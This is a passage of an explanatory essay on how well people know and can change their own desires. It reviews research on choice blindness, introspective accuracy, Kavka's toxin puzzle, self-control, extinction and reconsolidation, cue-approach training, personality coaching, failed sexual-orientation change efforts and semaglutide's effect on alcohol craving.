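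The effect occurs with tastes as well as faces. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which people tasted two jams, chose one, and then tasted it again to explain why they preferred it. When the experimenters secretly gave them the rejected jam instead, people missed the switch more than half the time.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people in these experiments notice that their choice has been swapped but say nothing. They might think they pressed the wrong key, or be reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a trick. The researchers ran two computer experiments, with 64 people in all, and swapped 8 of 30 choices. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the person had to explain the choice, and an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with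 surprise. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped trials.

People later identified swaps that they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils also widened more on swapped trials, whether or not they ever reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the mismatch but hesitate to report it, so they are less blind to their own choices than Johansson's group had thought.

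There is fairly strong evidence that people stayed silent about swaps they had noticed, but the pupil measurements don't show that they noticed every swap. The brain can register an error without the person being aware of it. Frith describes a study of skilled typists in which the experimenters secretly corrected some mistakes on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their own mistakes, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them took the blame for the inserted mistakes and were unaware of the corrected ones. Wider pupils could likewise reflect surprise that never reached awareness. The first experiment also asked people which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so it tested their memory of a guess about other people's tastes more than their knowledge of their own tastes.

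People may be easiest to fool about what they chose when they had no clear preference. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, had 30 people look at a face and a spiral superimposed on each other and choose which to concentrate on. A computer inferred the choice from their brain waves and displayed it, except on a quarter of the trials, when it displayed the other object. People were more likely to accept the false answer with confidence when their brain signals were weak and variable, and they were more confident in these false reports than in true ones. In preliminary tests, though, the computer identified the right object only about 78% of the time, so some of the supposedly false answers were probably true. The study also tested only choices about what to look at for a few seconds, which are very different from choices about what to want.

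People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it with the wrong movement, and that this false rejection altered their later preferences. People seem to judge what they chose from several sources, including their memory of the choice, what their hand did and what is now in front of them. If the memory is weak, the other sources can outweigh it.

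This suggests that a confident and detailed explanation is poor evidence that someone preferred a thing in the first place, but not that people are commonly mistaken about choices that matter to them, such as which dog to bring home.

### How much each feature counted

The strongest evidence in favour of introspection comes from a larger and more careful test of how much each feature counted in people's choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In the basic task, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which a table described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In one study, people chose between real films and had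 to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

To check these ratings, the researchers needed a way to infer from the choices alone what each person had cared about. The standard model gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person puts on that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715 to her. A smaller home with a fine kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so she takes the large one.

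People often use a simpler method than the full weighted sum. They may go by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. The method can change the outcome. If the same person counted size and kitchen equally, the large home would score 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the smaller one 1.4, so she would take the smaller one. For each person, Morris and colleagues looked for the method and weights that best accounted for the 100 choices, then compared these with the person's own report. They found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, so their studies had probably marked many accurate reports as wrong.

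The two sets of weights matched well. The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the study with films.

The average correlations fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when Morris and his collaborators left out people who seemed to have used a single attribute. This group included about half of those choosing homes, and it could have inflated the averages. Someone who goes only by size has a fitted weight of 1 for size and 0 for the other eight attributes, so she gets a perfect correlation just by naming size. The averages fell little further when the researchers also ignored any attribute that a person claimed not to have used. People who weighed several attributes still had a fair idea of how much each had counted.

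People knew less about the method they had used. Only 35% to 47% described it correctly, though that is still two or three times the rate expected from guessing.

Accurate reports needn't come from introspection. A person could remember which homes she picked and infer that she cares about size. The researchers therefore recruited observers, showed each one all 100 choices made by another person, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films (about 0.63 and 0.32). The choosers' advantage satisfies Nisbett and Wilson's own test of awareness, in a demanding version because these observers had far more information than a general description.

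The observers were still often right, so others could probably learn some of what people know about their own weights. Morris and his collaborators think introspection is the likeliest explanation for the remaining advantage, but don't claim to have proved it. The advantage might instead come from people knowing their own past. A person knows that she once hated living in a small flat, for example, and an observer doesn't. If so, people with more experience of renting homes should have been more accurate, and so should observers of a similar age and background to the person they were judging, but neither group was.

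The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions for the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32.

These findings and the stocking study could both be right, because people may know quite well how much weight they give to the features they are considering but very little about other influences on their choices. The people choosing homes judged the importance of nine attributes named in a table, all of them sensible reasons for choosing a home. Position in a row is not a sensible reason for choosing stockings, and nobody would have listed it. Morris and his collaborators also shuffled the order of the homes and the attributes, and they didn't ask about position. Someone could therefore have reported all nine weights accurately while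 leaning a little towards whichever home was on the right.

The home studies still leave much unknown. Real homes don't come with a table of attributes, and the experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The stakes were also low, and nobody had much to hide. Someone deciding whom to hire may have a reason not to notice, or not to admit, how much an applicant's accent counts. Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained why. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest, so Nora can't judge how well she knows her own weights by how well she feels she knows them.

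### Why a feature counts at all

The home studies didn't cover why size mattered to people. A person might want room for children, or have grown up sharing a bedroom, or like the idea of impressing visitors. She could give size a weight of 0.75 and report that weight exactly without knowing which of these was the reason. It is harder to test how well people know their reasons, because an experimenter can estimate the weights from 100 choices but can't tell from those choices where the weights came from.

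An experimenter can, however, give people a new attitude and see whether they know where it came from. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. When people think they have freely agreed to write such an essay, their views tend to shift towards what they wrote. Bem and McConnell asked their subjects what they had thought a week earlier, before the experiment. Those whose views had shifted said they had held their new opinion all along, while people in a comparison group remembered their old opinions accurately. The subjects whose views had shifted could report their new opinions but couldn't have explained what changed their minds, because they didn't know their minds had changed. This is some evidence against premise 4, though these people weren't trying to change their own attitudes.

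Research on implicit motives deals more directly with people's lasting reasons for acting. Psychologists show people ambiguous pictures, such as two people talking in an office, and ask them to make up a story about each one. Coders then count themes such as achievement, friendship and power. In theory, someone who finds power rewarding will keep inventing characters who influence each other, whether or not she thinks of herself as ambitious. If people knew their own motives, their story scores should agree with their answers to questionnaires about the same motives, but a meta-analysis by Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) found correlations of only about 0.1.

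Some of the disagreement could come from unreliable measurement. If two tests measure the same thing, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of, say, 0.6 for the stories and 0.8 for the questionnaires, that would be √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. The observed correlation is so much lower that the tests probably measure different things. The questionnaires may measure what a person values on reflection, and the stories what she finds rewarding. In that case, a low correlation doesn't show that she is wrong about herself. She may sincerely value friendship and also enjoy getting her way, much as Nora judges that she should avoid cake and is drawn to it anyway. She would be wrong about herself only if she denied enjoying getting her way, and the questionnaires may not have included that question.

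Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows her present sensations and what she is paying attention to, and that she knows more than any observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans. Nora can easily tell that she craves sweets, but she can't observe the process that produced the craving. She can trace it part of the way, perhaps to the shop where she used to stop after work, but not to the brain circuits that respond to sugar. If introspection has a firm limit, it is most likely at the hard-wired source of reward, which people have to learn about from biology.

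### Attention and outside help

Above that level, the limit may be less firm than it looks. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that people are unaware of many mental processes only because they aren't attending to them. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a visual task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Anyone who isn't busy can easily see the gorilla, but a word flashed for a hundredth of a second may be too faint to see however hard one looks. Morris proposes that people could learn to notice some mental events because those events are like the gorilla.

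Someone guessing how common murder is may try to think of examples and judge by how easily they come to mind. According to Morris, she might learn to notice that she was doing this. But she probably couldn't learn to observe how her memory retrieved the examples.

Therapists have long assumed something like this. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to notice the automatic thoughts that come before a bad mood, often by writing them down. Aaron Beck, who developed the therapy, reported that his patients had been only dimly aware of such thoughts until he directed their attention to them. But a patient might also pick up a plausible theory from her therapist and apply it to herself, which is what Nisbett and Wilson think people generally do. Morris grants that his idea has much indirect evidence but very little direct evidence.

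Nisbett and Wilson had said that their experiments didn't rule out better reports from people coached in introspection. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) tested something close to this. They repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped people describe how they had chosen. After this guidance, people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% in the original experiment. The interview may have directed their attention to the process of choosing, or it may simply have given them more time to fix the chosen face in memory. Either way, noticing a swap shows that a person knows what she chose, but not whether an interviewer could help her discover how much each feature had influenced her choice, let alone why.

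Frith argues that people recognize the causes of other people's behaviour better than the causes of their own, and that discussing their reasons with others helps them understand themselves better. This seems to conflict with the home studies, in which observers did worse than the people they were observing. Perhaps observers do better when the true cause is unflattering than when they are judging how much someone cares about a feature of a home, such as its kitchen.

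Friends are less help in understanding our motives when they share our mistaken theories. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson cite, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The participants insisted that the others had not affected them, and outsiders who heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference. Talking it over would only have confirmed the error. Latané and Darley had to vary the number of bystanders in an experiment to find the cause.

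Nisbett and Wilson remark that if people knew about influences like these, they would try to counteract them. People can do this without feeling the influence. A shopper who has read about the stockings can look along the row again in the opposite direction before she decides, even if the pair on the right still looks better to her.

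## Can a person decide to want something?

Knowing about an influence, as the stocking shopper does, doesn't remove it. Nora is well aware of her craving for cake, and she would have lost it years ago if deciding to were enough.

Philosophers disagree about why deciding to want something isn't enough to make a person want it. Humans may lack the ability, just as they can't see ultraviolet light, in which case some other mind might have it. Or perhaps nothing a person could adopt at will would count as a desire, in which case no mind could decide what to want.

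### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. If she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is then free to change her mind.

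Getting rich this way is harder than it seems. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, then at midnight she doesn't intend to drink. She could force herself to drink by hiring someone to kill her if she refuses, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis. She can also see in advance that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will gain her nothing and put her in pain for a day.

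Kavka concludes that nobody can produce an intention on cue, the way one can raise an arm. An intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The million dollars is an excellent reason to have the intention but no reason to drink the toxin. He thinks belief is similar, since people can't believe whatever they want to. The conclusion is hard to accept because, as *On the Rationalist* points out, most people feel they could form the intention, especially for a million dollars. Kavka himself allows at one point that forming it may be extremely difficult rather than impossible.

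The same two kinds of reason apply to desires. If Nora's uncle offers her a thousand pounds to want celery at noon, she has a reason to want it, but the offer doesn't make the celery any nicer. Her health likewise gives her a reason to stop wanting cake, but it doesn't make cake taste any worse.

But a person can want to do something that she is certain she won't do, even though she can't intend to do it. An addict who has locked himself in for the night may crave the drug while being sure that he won't take it. So although the person in Kavka's puzzle can't intend to drink the toxin because he foresees that he won't drink it, such foresight needn't stop anyone from acquiring a desire. Showing that nobody can desire at will takes a further argument.

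### Millgram's pill

The philosopher Elijah Millgram took up this question in "Deciding to Desire" (1998), which he also included in his book *Practical Induction*. He argued against instrumentalism, the view that all reasoning about what to do is reasoning about means. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), he explains that this view is appealing because it is hard to see what could support a decision except a goal or desire the person already has. If instrumentalism is right, people can reason about how to get what they want, but not about their basic desires, which give them reasons to act and need no support themselves.

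Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, reads Millgram's argument as a reduction to absurdity. If basic desires needed no support, people could rationally choose to want anything at any time. They can't, so desires must need support from something else.

An instrumentalist could reply that people merely lack the right mental machinery, so Millgram imagines a pill that supplies it. Suppose Nora, who has never seen any merit in blue bottle tops, takes a pill to make her want them. The next morning she feels a tug towards one in the gutter. She remembers the pill, still thinks bottle tops worthless, and decides it would be crazy to spend her Saturday collecting them. For Millgram, something counts as a desire only if the person takes it as a reason, other things being equal, to go after its object. Nora doesn't take the tug as a reason to do anything, so the pill hasn't given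 her a desire, and a stronger pill wouldn't either.

Buckareff's review *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction* quotes Millgram's claim that desires "must involve backward-directed inferential commitments". Beliefs have such commitments too. If Nora believes that the bakery is shut, she is committed to having some ground for the belief, and should drop it if her only ground turns out to be last year's opening hours. Millgram thinks that a desire similarly commits a person to there being something desirable about its object, and that pleasure is the best guide to whether there is. A second-order desire can't support a desire in this way. Nora might wish that she wanted bottle tops, but her wish is no evidence that they are worth having.

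In place of instrumentalism, Millgram proposes that people learn what to want from experience. In an earlier essay on pleasure, Millgram called this "something very like induction". In Buckareff's example, a man finds one pint of stout after another worth drinking and concludes that stout in general is worth drinking. Buckareff raises the objection that the man may only be predicting that he will enjoy the next pint and combining this prediction with an existing desire for beer. Millgram replies that when people enter a new area of life, they often have no earlier desire that fits what they discover there. Buckareff isn't sure that this is enough, and a general desire to enjoy oneself seems to fit many discoveries.

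On Millgram's view, Nora can't decide to like celery, but she can try it in different ways and may find it worth wanting.

### Is it impossible or only difficult?

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that if someone could change how broccoli tasted to her at will, she could also change her desire to eat it at will. The obstacle to changing the desire would then be a fact about human taste, not about desire. Shemmer thinks this reply concedes too much, because a desire that follows from a taste still depends on something beyond itself, which is what Millgram had claimed. The harder question is whether people could change at will what they want for its own sake.

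Shemmer replies that if the pill gives Nora a genuine desire for bottle tops, an instrumentalist should say that she has some reason to collect them, however odd the desire's origin. If it doesn't, the pill has failed, but people might still be able to create desires in some other way. Acting on such a desire isn't obviously crazy either. People buy expensive gadgets that they wouldn't think worth wanting if they didn't happen to want them.

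Frankfurt's unwilling addict poses a further difficulty for the pill argument. He too may think it crazy to act on his craving. By Millgram's test, the craving would then not be a desire, although it is just the sort of thing people wish they could change. The argument also applies only to acquiring a desire. Someone who loses one isn't left with an unsupported attitude, so even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't explain why Nora can't decide to stop craving cake.

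Shemmer still has to explain why people so rarely seem to desire at will. He suggests that desiring at will is an action like any other, and that rational people act only when their existing motives favour it. Most people could sing in a library but don't. Similarly, Nora has no motive to develop a passion for bottle tops. But this doesn't explain her craving for cake, which she still has despite several motives to lose it.

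According to Shemmer, both instrumentalists and their opponents usually assume that people can't directly and deliberately control what they want for its own sake, with Gilbert Harman a notable exception. Harman's essay on Kavka's case, *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998, in a collection edited by Coleman and Morris), asks whether someone who gets a million dollars just for intending to drink a toxin would have any reason to drink it. If people have the control Harman allows them, she might. To get the million, she could adopt a desire to drink the toxin for its own sake, and on an instrumentalist view that desire would be a reason to drink it. But if she expects to drop the desire a minute after midnight, she still doesn't intend to drink.

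Board games may be the best everyday evidence for Harman's view that a person can decide to want something. People who don't care who wins can come to care for an evening, partly because the game is dull otherwise. But perhaps they only decide to play, and playing makes them care. A player who stays bored can't start caring about the score just by deciding to.

This suggests that people, at least, have little ability to adopt a desire at will, though it doesn't show that doing so is a contradiction. How the brain works may explain why the ability is so limited.

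### Desire as what the brain treats as reward

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder base their theory of desire on the neuroscience of reward. The more usual theory is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will bring it about. For Arpaly and Schroeder, wanting something for its own sake is a matter of what the brain's reward system registers as good or bad. Haas quotes their definition in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*: to have an intrinsic desire about a state of affairs p is "to constitute p as a reward or a punishment". Arpaly and Schroeder compare this claim to the discovery that water is H2O.

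The theory allows for people to want things other than pleasant feelings. If a father wants his daughter to be safe, his brain treats her safety as the reward. News that her plane has landed sets off the reward signal, but he doesn't want the signal itself.

If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, argument can change some desires easily and others hardly at all. Suppose Nora wants to walk down a certain street only because she believes it has a bakery. If she learns that the bakery has closed, the desire goes. Thomas Nagel called desires of this kind motivated because, as Hawkins explains, people have them for reasons they recognize. Nora's desire for sweetness doesn't depend on such a belief. She can accept every argument against sugar while her brain goes on treating sweetness as a reward.

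*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a related limit, that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. A doctor who tells Nora that sugar is bad for her heart can give her a desire to avoid it, since she already wants to live. But she then has both the new desire and her craving for sugar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others hold that judging something good can move a person to act without any earlier desire. In that case the doctor might change what Nora does more directly, but the craving could remain.

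An argument can persuade someone to seek out experiences that will change what her brain treats as a reward, but being convinced isn't enough by itself to change it.

The comparison with H2O awkwardly implies that a creature without a reward system would have no intrinsic desires, however stubbornly it pursued something, just as nothing without H2O is water. Anyone who doubts this can treat the theory as an account only of how desire works in people and other animals. The limit on argument would then apply to them, but not necessarily to a mind with a different design.

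The gap between "wanting" and "liking" gives some support to the idea that desires can ignore beliefs. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The addict in us all*, find this gap in ordinary cravings for peanuts or chocolate as well as in addiction, and they contrast such cravings with "cognitive desires", which respond to reasons. They also distinguish a lasting disposition to want something from the urge felt at a given moment. Nora has the disposition even when she is asleep, but feels the urge only when something such as the bakery window triggers it.

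### Changing an urge by imagining

Urges are easier to influence than dispositions. A person has some control over an urge because what she imagines can make it stronger or weaker. Haas describes an example from the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith in which Frog and Toad, characters from a children's story, are trying not to eat any more cookies. Thinking of the cookies as unappealing lumps of fat helps them resist.

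According to Kennett and Smith, Frog and Toad don't do this on purpose. The thought just occurs to them because they are disposed to have such thoughts at such times. But people can also direct their thoughts deliberately. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ian is watching television when he should be painting the shed. He orders himself to get up, which may turn his attention to the shed and strengthen his desire to paint it.

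When Nora pictures cake as a lump of fat and finds it less tempting, she has changed the urge itself and not just its effect on her behaviour. But she can't choose how well this works, because the picture relies on her existing dislike of eating fat. If she imagines celery in loving detail and it still seems dull, trying harder may not help. There is also no reason to expect a minute of imagining to change her lasting disposition to want cake, which may produce the same urge tomorrow.

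### Resisting a desire without changing it

Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, argues that willpower consists of many brief mental actions. A craving produces a stream of what he calls response pulses, each usually lasting a fraction of a second. Nora's eyes turn to the cake, her hand starts to move, or she remembers the taste. She can look away, hold back her hand or suppress the memory. To resist the craving for ten minutes, she has to do this repeatedly and with some skill.

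Sripada's evidence comes partly from laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word, such as "red", in ink of a different colour and have to name the ink colour. They usually succeed, but even after hundreds of trials they feel a pull to read the word and have to suppress it each time. Suppressing it gives them control over each response but no direct control over the reading habit that produces the pull.

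Sripada thinks emotions and cravings work the same way. A man whose boss has humiliated him can bring his attention back to his email whenever it strays, but he can't directly switch off the anger that keeps distracting him. He can weaken it indirectly by reinterpreting what happened at the meeting, much as Frog and Toad reinterpret the cookies.

If self-control consists of the abilities these tasks measure, people who do badly at the tasks should also have more trouble controlling themselves in daily life. Studies of people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder fit this prediction, but among people without psychiatric disorders the correlation is modest. Sripada suggests that the tasks are too easy to pick up ordinary differences. This is plausible, but it would mean that the tasks provide weaker evidence about most people.

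Haas thinks people can resist very strong desires, but doubts that anyone can resist their strongest. She describes three decision systems in the brain: a hard-wired one, a habitual one that relies on how past actions turned out, and a deliberative one that compares possible futures. Each begins to assess the options and estimates how accurate its assessment will be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy takes control, the others stop, and the person does whatever that system values most.

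That conclusion depends a good deal on how "strongest desire" is defined. Haas defines it as the desire for whatever the winning system values most, so if Nora leaves the cake, her desire for it can't have been the strongest. In an earlier paper that Haas criticizes, Sripada held that a person's judgement can block a desire even while it remains her strongest. The two disagree about how to rank desires, but on either account Nora can turn down cake that she still badly wants.

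Dill and Holton likewise argue that a person can exercise self-control when she deliberates, when she forms an intention and when she carries it out. At each point she may already have the unwanted desire, and her task is to keep it from determining what she does.

Two of Sripada's examples show that resisting a desire can be very different from changing it. Ro badly wants a cigarette and makes an effort to resist until the desire passes. Mo takes a pill that tastes like candy and never wants to smoke again. Ro may want a cigarette again tomorrow, but Sripada's point is that only Ro has exercised self-control.

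Resistance might still change a desire slowly. Dill and Holton expect a desire from past rewards to fade if its object stops giving pleasure, or if nothing else reinforces it. If the object keeps giving pleasure, the desire will grow stronger even in someone who now believes the object is harmful. Each slice of cake Nora refuses is one less reinforcement, so her decisions can help weaken the craving, though she can't decide how long it will take. In rats, a desire created by an addictive drug may last for much of the animal's life.

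## What has changed people's wants in practice?

If Nora walked past the bakery every evening without buying anything, the sight of it should gradually tempt her less. Psychologists call this extinction and have studied it more than any other way of weakening a want. People's wants have also changed through months of effort, medicines, and electrodes in the brain, sometimes by accident. These cases test premise 4 of the commenter's argument, that people can't change a motive they can't see, and give some idea of how deep a change can go.

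### Extinction and relapse

In a typical experiment, a tone comes before food until the animal responds to the tone alone. The experimenter then plays the tone without the food, and the response dwindles. The simplest explanation is that the animal unlearns the connection. A well-known model of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, has this consequence. In a simple version, the strength of the connection, V, changes after each tone by

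ΔV = α(λ − V),

where α is the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if food follows and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose α is 0.2 and V has reached 1. The first tone without food lowers V to 0.8, the second lowers it to 0.64, and after ten it is about 0.11. Eventually the animal is back where it started, as if it had never heard the tone before.

Real animals don't return to their original state after extinction. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways an extinguished response can come back: with time alone (spontaneous recovery), after the animal gets some food without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal returns to the place where it first learned the connection (renewal). None of these should happen if extinction had erased the original learning.

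The psychologist Mark Bouton, who did much of this work, concluded that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first. The animal has learned that the tone means food, and also that it recently hasn't meant food in this place. The second memory depends more on the surroundings. *The Plasticity of Extinction*, which applies the idea to addiction, reports that Pavlov had suspected something similar.

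It would explain a common pattern of relapse. In experiments described in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, animals learn to take a drug in one chamber, stop seeking it in a second chamber where no drug comes, and start again when returned to the first. A patient who goes home from a clinic is in a similar position. Therapists have tried to extinguish cravings by repeatedly showing smokers things like an ashtray without letting them smoke, but *Minding the Gap* warns that these cravings can return in the same ways.

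Extinction therefore affects Nora's learned values but doesn't necessarily remove them. After a month on an island with no cake, she might feel cured until she next turned the corner by the bakery. When a response returns, some of the old learning must have survived, though some may have been lost. Extinction doesn't require introspection, since rats manage without it. Nora needs to know which cues to face, but a friend who walked home with her could probably tell her.

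### Can a memory be rewritten?

Some researchers think a different procedure can alter the original memory. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats that a tone meant a shock. Later they played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The rats were much less afraid of the tone afterwards. The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't heard the tone again before the injection. The researchers concluded that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, and that the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation.

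If so, a well-timed treatment might permanently weaken a craving. Yan-Xue Xue and colleagues (2012) tested this by showing people who had been addicted to heroin a short reminder of the drug ten minutes before a session of extinction. These people reported less craving in response to heroin cues than people who had extinction without a well-timed reminder, and the difference remained 180 days later. In a 2019 study of 90 heavy drinkers, Ravi Das and colleagues reported that participants drank less after an infusion of ketamine if they had first recalled memories of drinking.

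These results are promising, but the method hasn't proved dependable. When Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated an influential experiment that had combined a reminder with extinction to remove learned fear, they found no lasting benefit. It is also hard to show that a memory is gone. If a craving doesn't return for six months, the memory behind it may be gone, or the person may just not have encountered the right reminder.

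### Training without rewards

A preference can also grow stronger without any reward. Tom Schonberg and colleagues introduced a method called cue-approach training in 2014. People first bid money for snacks, which shows how much they want each one. They then watch pictures of the snacks. A tone sounds during some pictures, and they have to press a button before the picture disappears. The same snacks always get the tone, though nobody tells the participants this. When they later choose between two snacks they had valued about equally, they tend to choose the one that came with the tone.

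*The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* (Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of tests, ten experiments with 255 people. Forty minutes of training was enough to shift choices. If training had no effect, people would pick the trained item half the time. They picked it in 62% of choices between well-liked snacks when a visual cue replaced the tone, and in 58% when the tone was unpleasant. The method also worked for abstract art and pleasant photographs. An early experiment with faces found little effect, but in an improved version people picked the trained face about 70% of the time, the largest effect in the ten experiments. Two experiments with unpleasant photographs found no reliable change.

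The effect depends on people having to respond quickly. Earlier studies found no effect when people pressed a button without a cue, or when the cue left them a full second to respond. Salomon and colleagues think the training works by drawing attention to the item at the right moment. *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training* considers another possibility, that people find it rewarding to press the button in time, which would mean the method does involve reward.

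Eighty-four participants came back one to six months later. They still favoured the trained faces after a month (67% for the faces they had liked most) and the trained art after six months (61%), though in another group the preference for trained art had faded to 57% after four months, which could be chance. Some of the persistence could come from having chosen an item before rather than from the training, because the follow-up used the same pairs as the first session and people were very likely to repeat their earlier choices.

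Participants in these experiments didn't have to examine why they liked a snack. The training probably changed a learned value modestly, mostly affecting choices between snacks they already liked about equally. It might lead Nora to pick an apple over a pear, but it's less likely to overcome her much stronger preference for cake over either.

### Deliberate changes of personality

Personality traits are broader than preferences, but they include some. An extravert, for example, talks more at parties and usually wants to go to them.

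Therapy often changes traits without aiming to. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* summarizes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies that found marked changes over an average of 24 weeks. People mainly became less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and low mood) and, to a smaller extent, more extraverted. Most of the change came in the first few weeks. Patients who recover from depression may score as less neurotic simply because they are no longer depressed.

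A better test is to recruit people who aren't ill and let them decide what to change. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) sets out a plan for such a trial, with a smartphone chatbot as the coach. The trial lasted three months and had 1,523 participants, and Mirjam Stieger and her collaborators published the results in 2021. People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less of one reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, but rated them at only 0.35, and they didn't reliably notice the decreases. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

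The comparison group waited only one month before starting the same programme, so after that there was nobody to compare the participants with. People who volunteer to change themselves may also be inclined to see a change. The friends' reports are some protection against this, but many friends presumably knew about the project. Friends can also see only behaviour, and someone who has taught herself to chat with strangers may still want to be at home.

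Wishing for a change and planning it don't seem to be enough. Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) gave 377 students weekly challenges over 15 weeks, such as greeting a cashier for those who wanted to be more outgoing. Students who completed more challenges changed more, while accepting challenges without completing them did not help. This fits with the difficulty of wanting something just by deciding to. The students could decide to greet the cashier, but any change in what they enjoyed had to follow from doing it.

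It is less clear whether people needed to understand themselves to change. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a study of a digital programme, tried to separate the effects of gaining insight, practising new behaviour and using one's strengths. The three rose and fell together so closely that they behaved like a single factor. Increases in that factor were followed a week later by increases in extraversion and emotional stability, but the study can't show that insight would have worked without practice, or that practice needed insight.

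### When effort fails

Many people have tried at least as hard to change their sexual orientation, often for years and under great pressure from their families or churches. An American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that such efforts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. Most participants remained attracted to their own sex, and few became attracted to the other.

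Later surveys had similar results. John Dehlin and colleagues (2015) questioned 1,612 current and former members of the Mormon church who had experienced same-sex attraction. At least 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change their orientation, typically by several methods, and they overwhelmingly described the attempts as useless or damaging. In a survey of 1,518 lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans, John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) found that those who had gone through change efforts had almost twice the odds of having considered suicide as those who had not, after adjusting for childhood adversity. Surveys can't prove that the efforts caused the harm, because people from hostile surroundings are more likely to go through them, and those surroundings could themselves cause harm. But there is no evidence of a benefit that could justify the risk.

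The people involved knew very well whom they were attracted to, so poor introspection doesn't explain these failures. Many sincerely wanted to change but had no means of doing it, which makes this an unusually clear case of being unable to reach a motive.

Learned traits can also be hard to change. A native accent can resist years of effort, so these failures don't show that sexual orientation is determined by genes. A wish to change it doesn't show that anything was wrong with it either, since much of the distress that led people to try came from other people's disapproval, which can change.

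### A drug that weakens a craving

Medicines can sometimes change wants that effort can't. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and the brain also makes. Some patients who took drugs of this kind to lose weight reported that they had also, unexpectedly, lost interest in drinking alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested low doses of semaglutide for nine weeks in 48 people with the disorder, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to drink less. Craving fell more in the semaglutide group than in the placebo group. The standardized effect was 0.39, and the researchers count 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. The semaglutide group also had fewer drinks on the days when they drank,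 but they drank on just as many days, and the fall in their average daily drinking could have been due to chance.

The trial included a two-hour laboratory session in which people could have their favourite drink. Those on semaglutide drank considerably less. This result is weaker than it looks, because some people chose not to drink at all and the analysis covered only 25 of the 48 participants.

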